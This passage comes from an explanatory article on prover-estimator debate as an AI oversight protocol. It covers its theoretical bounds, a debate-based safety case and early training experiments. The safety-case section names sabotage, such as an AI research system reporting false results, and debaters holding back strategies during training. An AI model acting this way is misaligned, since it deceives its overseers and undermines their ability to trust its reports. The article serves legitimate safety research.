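- Errors add up over the rounds, so δ has to be η/(2*d* + 1). This turns 1/δ<sup>2</sup> into roughly *d*<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>.

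As the earlier example showed, honesty is sure to pay only if η is smaller than the reward gap between an honest and a dishonest prover. If the dishonest one answers a share ε of the questions wrongly, that gap is ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. Substituting it for η gives a circuit size of the order of

*q* 2<sup>3*q*</sup> *n* *d*<sup>2</sup> ρ<sup>2(*d*+1)</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>.

With five rounds, the new factor ρ<sup>2(*d*+1)</sup> is 4,096 for ρ = 2, about 17 million for ρ = 4 and about 69 billion for ρ = 8. For ρ = 2, eight subclaims per split, a 1,000-bit question and ε = 0.01, the circuit has about 10<sup>20</sup> gates, ignoring constant factors. Nobody could build a circuit that large, and many of its gates may require running Alice's model. The formula gives only an upper limit, though, and a trained network might do the same job with far less computation.

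The limit also affects the claim by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that debate takes less computation than writing out the full argument when ρ is much smaller than *q*. A full argument has about *q*<sup>*d*</sup> steps, but the limit on Bob's circuit grows as ρ<sup>2*d*</sup>. In a deep tree, the proof therefore shows that debate takes less computation only if ρ is below the square root of *q*. For eight subclaims the square root is about 2.8, so an argument that needs any five of them meets this condition, but one that needs seven doesn't.

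Redundancy makes Bob's task harder by adding subclaims. Suppose a claim depends on three links, and Alice supports each with five pieces of evidence instead of one. If she presents all 15 pieces at once, the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> rises from 512 to about 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

Alice can avoid most of this increase by adding a round. She first offers the three links, then the five pieces of evidence for the link she picks. The widest split now has five subclaims, so *q* = 5 and 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is 32,768. If each link needs a majority of its five pieces and all the evidence is true, the honest minimum hardly changes, going from 1/25 with one round (ρ = 5) to 1/27 with two (ρ = 3). With the other factors included, the limit on the size of Bob's circuit is about 700 million times smaller.

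In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob only has to solve the linear programme for the current split, so he doesn't need such a circuit. With 15 subclaims, there are at most 32,767 overturning sets to consider.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, written for the 2025 version, lists open problems about these computational requirements. One is to remove any of the factors in the size of Bob's circuit or prove that it is unavoidable. Another is to find a protocol that gives Bob a smaller computing advantage over Alice. A third is to determine whether the proof needs an exponential-time procedure to find Bob's strategy, and what natural assumptions would allow a faster one.

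The institute linked a factor of 2<sup>*q*</sup> to the old definition of stability and asked for a better one. The 2026 version changed the definition, but Bob's circuit still grows exponentially with *q*, and faster than before.

Another problem concerns arguments that are stable except at one point. For example, a debater might restate a vague question before giving plenty of evidence, and an error in the restatement would ruin everything after it. The institute says the 2025 theorems assume such fragile parts are known to everyone, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It expects accidental mistakes to do less damage than deliberate ones, and suggests proving that a weaker kind of stability is enough to prevent the deliberate ones.

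### What the prover's payoff shows

The 2026 version combines completeness and soundness into a theorem about trained debaters. Choose an ε and set η to ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. The theorem has two conditions:

- Stability and A-provability each fail on at most a share ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> of the questions.
- The debaters are close enough to a Stackelberg equilibrium that neither could gain as much as ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> by changing strategy.

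Alice then answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

To see why, suppose she answers a share γ of the questions wrongly. Soundness and the second condition keep her average payoff below (1 − γ + 2ε)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. An honest strategy would earn her at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, allowing for the questions on which stability or A-provability fails. Since she can't gain as much as ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> by switching to it, γ must be less than 5ε.

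The conditions are very demanding. Guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy requires ε = 0.01. With ρ = 2 and five rounds, stability and A-provability can then each fail on at most one question in 6,400. With ρ = 4, the limit is one in about 410,000. A higher ρ admits more arguments but allows fewer exceptions, so trainers would have to choose their questions very carefully.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that trainers can judge from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. If Bob is playing well and her average payoff is *V*, she answers more than a share ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>*V* − 2ε of the questions correctly. With ρ = 2, *d* = 5 rounds and ε = 0.01, a payoff of 0.015 means she is right at least 94 per cent of the time, while a payoff of 0.008 guarantees only 49 per cent.

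A high payoff is reassuring only if Bob is well trained. In the ten-subclaim example, Alice could earn 0.9 by lying to a Bob who called every subclaim false. A good Bob can limit any prover's payoff to about 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, which is 1/64 here, so an average payoff far above that means Bob needs more training.

### When there is no stable argument

When Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, her payoff is too low to train her to be honest, but lying isn't rewarded either. The system is therefore unhelpful on such questions.

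This matters for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They wanted to rule out sabotage, such as the system reporting false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

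1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium.
2. At equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

Stability matters for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues say that where stability fails, the protocol will return no answer, so an unstable argument doesn't lead to a false answer. But the rules make Alice answer yes or no, so people would have to notice the low average payoff and disregard her answers to questions of that kind.

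The UK AI Security Institute says the current theorems guarantee nothing about the debate's output when a problem has no perfect answer. It suggests defining honesty as a weaker standard than correctness, so that the system would at least give its real best guess.

The fourth claim is necessary because the second allows some mistakes. Buhl and colleagues imagine two copies of the system. One discusses research with developers but can't run code. The other works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does work that would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back a report, and the developers reset the data centre. These limits are meant to keep a few bad answers from doing much harm.

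Buhl and colleagues didn't think their sketch could yet support a strong argument for safety. In particular, nobody knew how to show that the debaters were not holding back good strategies during training. One test they propose is to freeze Alice, train Bob further and see whether her reward falls. The same test would help trainers decide whether Bob is good enough for Alice's payoff to be informative. The third claim also requires training to continue for as long as the system is in use.

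### The first experiment

Only one published experiment appears to have trained language models with prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer was correct. Alice and Bob both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

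Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Bob learned in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, so she had at most 20 updates. Neither improved reliably. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her behaviour barely changed from the original model's.

Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The larger one used 200 gigabytes of graphics memory and took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Bob gave probabilities near 50 per cent throughout, although he could read the passage.

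Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't translate into behaviour that models can learn by standard training. They describe the failures as structural, not a result of small scale. The experiment doesn't establish this, since they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes. They report mainly training curves and give no accuracy figures for the two simpler methods they planned to compare with debate.

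The training also differed from the protocol in that Bob learned to minimise his Brier score, the average squared error of his probabilities, instead of Alice's reward. This score treats each subclaim separately, so it doesn't discourage the independent probabilities of 0.9 that Alice could exploit in the ten-subclaim example.

Guan and Hou tried to meet the stability requirement by taking a majority vote over several checks of the final subclaim. Repeated checks can make the judge more reliable, but they don't change how easily one false subclaim overturns a conclusion. The debates also contained no deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment therefore shows practical difficulties in training small models, but it doesn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation or how burdensome its stability requirement is.

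Tests of debate in general have been more encouraging. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested models on code, logic and mathematics. Debate improved on consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, but only when the judge was capable enough. This is evidence that debate can help a judge, but it doesn't show how often honest arguments are stable.

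### What researchers want to test

Brown-Cohen and Irving thought that following the protocol exactly might be too restrictive for a first working experiment, and the 2026 version recommends keeping its main features. Alice should propose and defend a solution while Bob looks for flaws and says how plausible her evidence is. To get Bob's probabilities, researchers could ask a model the same question several times and count its answers, or use the probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false". They should also update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy. Guan and Hou updated Bob five times for each update to Alice, but Bob didn't learn enough for this to help.

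Guan and Hou suggest fixing the basic problems before training both debaters together. They would first make the judge's answers consistent, then collect coherent subclaims and train Bob on those alone. Alice would learn against a frozen Bob before the two trained together. Tests with hidden flaws would come last.

Pfau calls his proposed questions about textbook proofs, described earlier, "proof advice". He intends them to stand in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. He expects language models to carry over some ability from problems with checkable answers to looser questions like these. He thinks debate's usefulness depends on how many resources it takes to make that ability more reliable.

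Irving wrote in the same discussion that experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained judges to engage deeply with each debate, and researchers to check whether those judges reach the right answer with very high reliability. She warned that researchers who aim only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, and so have to make each one cheap and shallow.

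The UK AI Security Institute lists a more direct test of stability in a post about its alignment agenda. Researchers would make small changes during debates between people and between AI systems, then measure how much the outcomes change. The institute also wants a dataset that shows whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice when AI systems debate.
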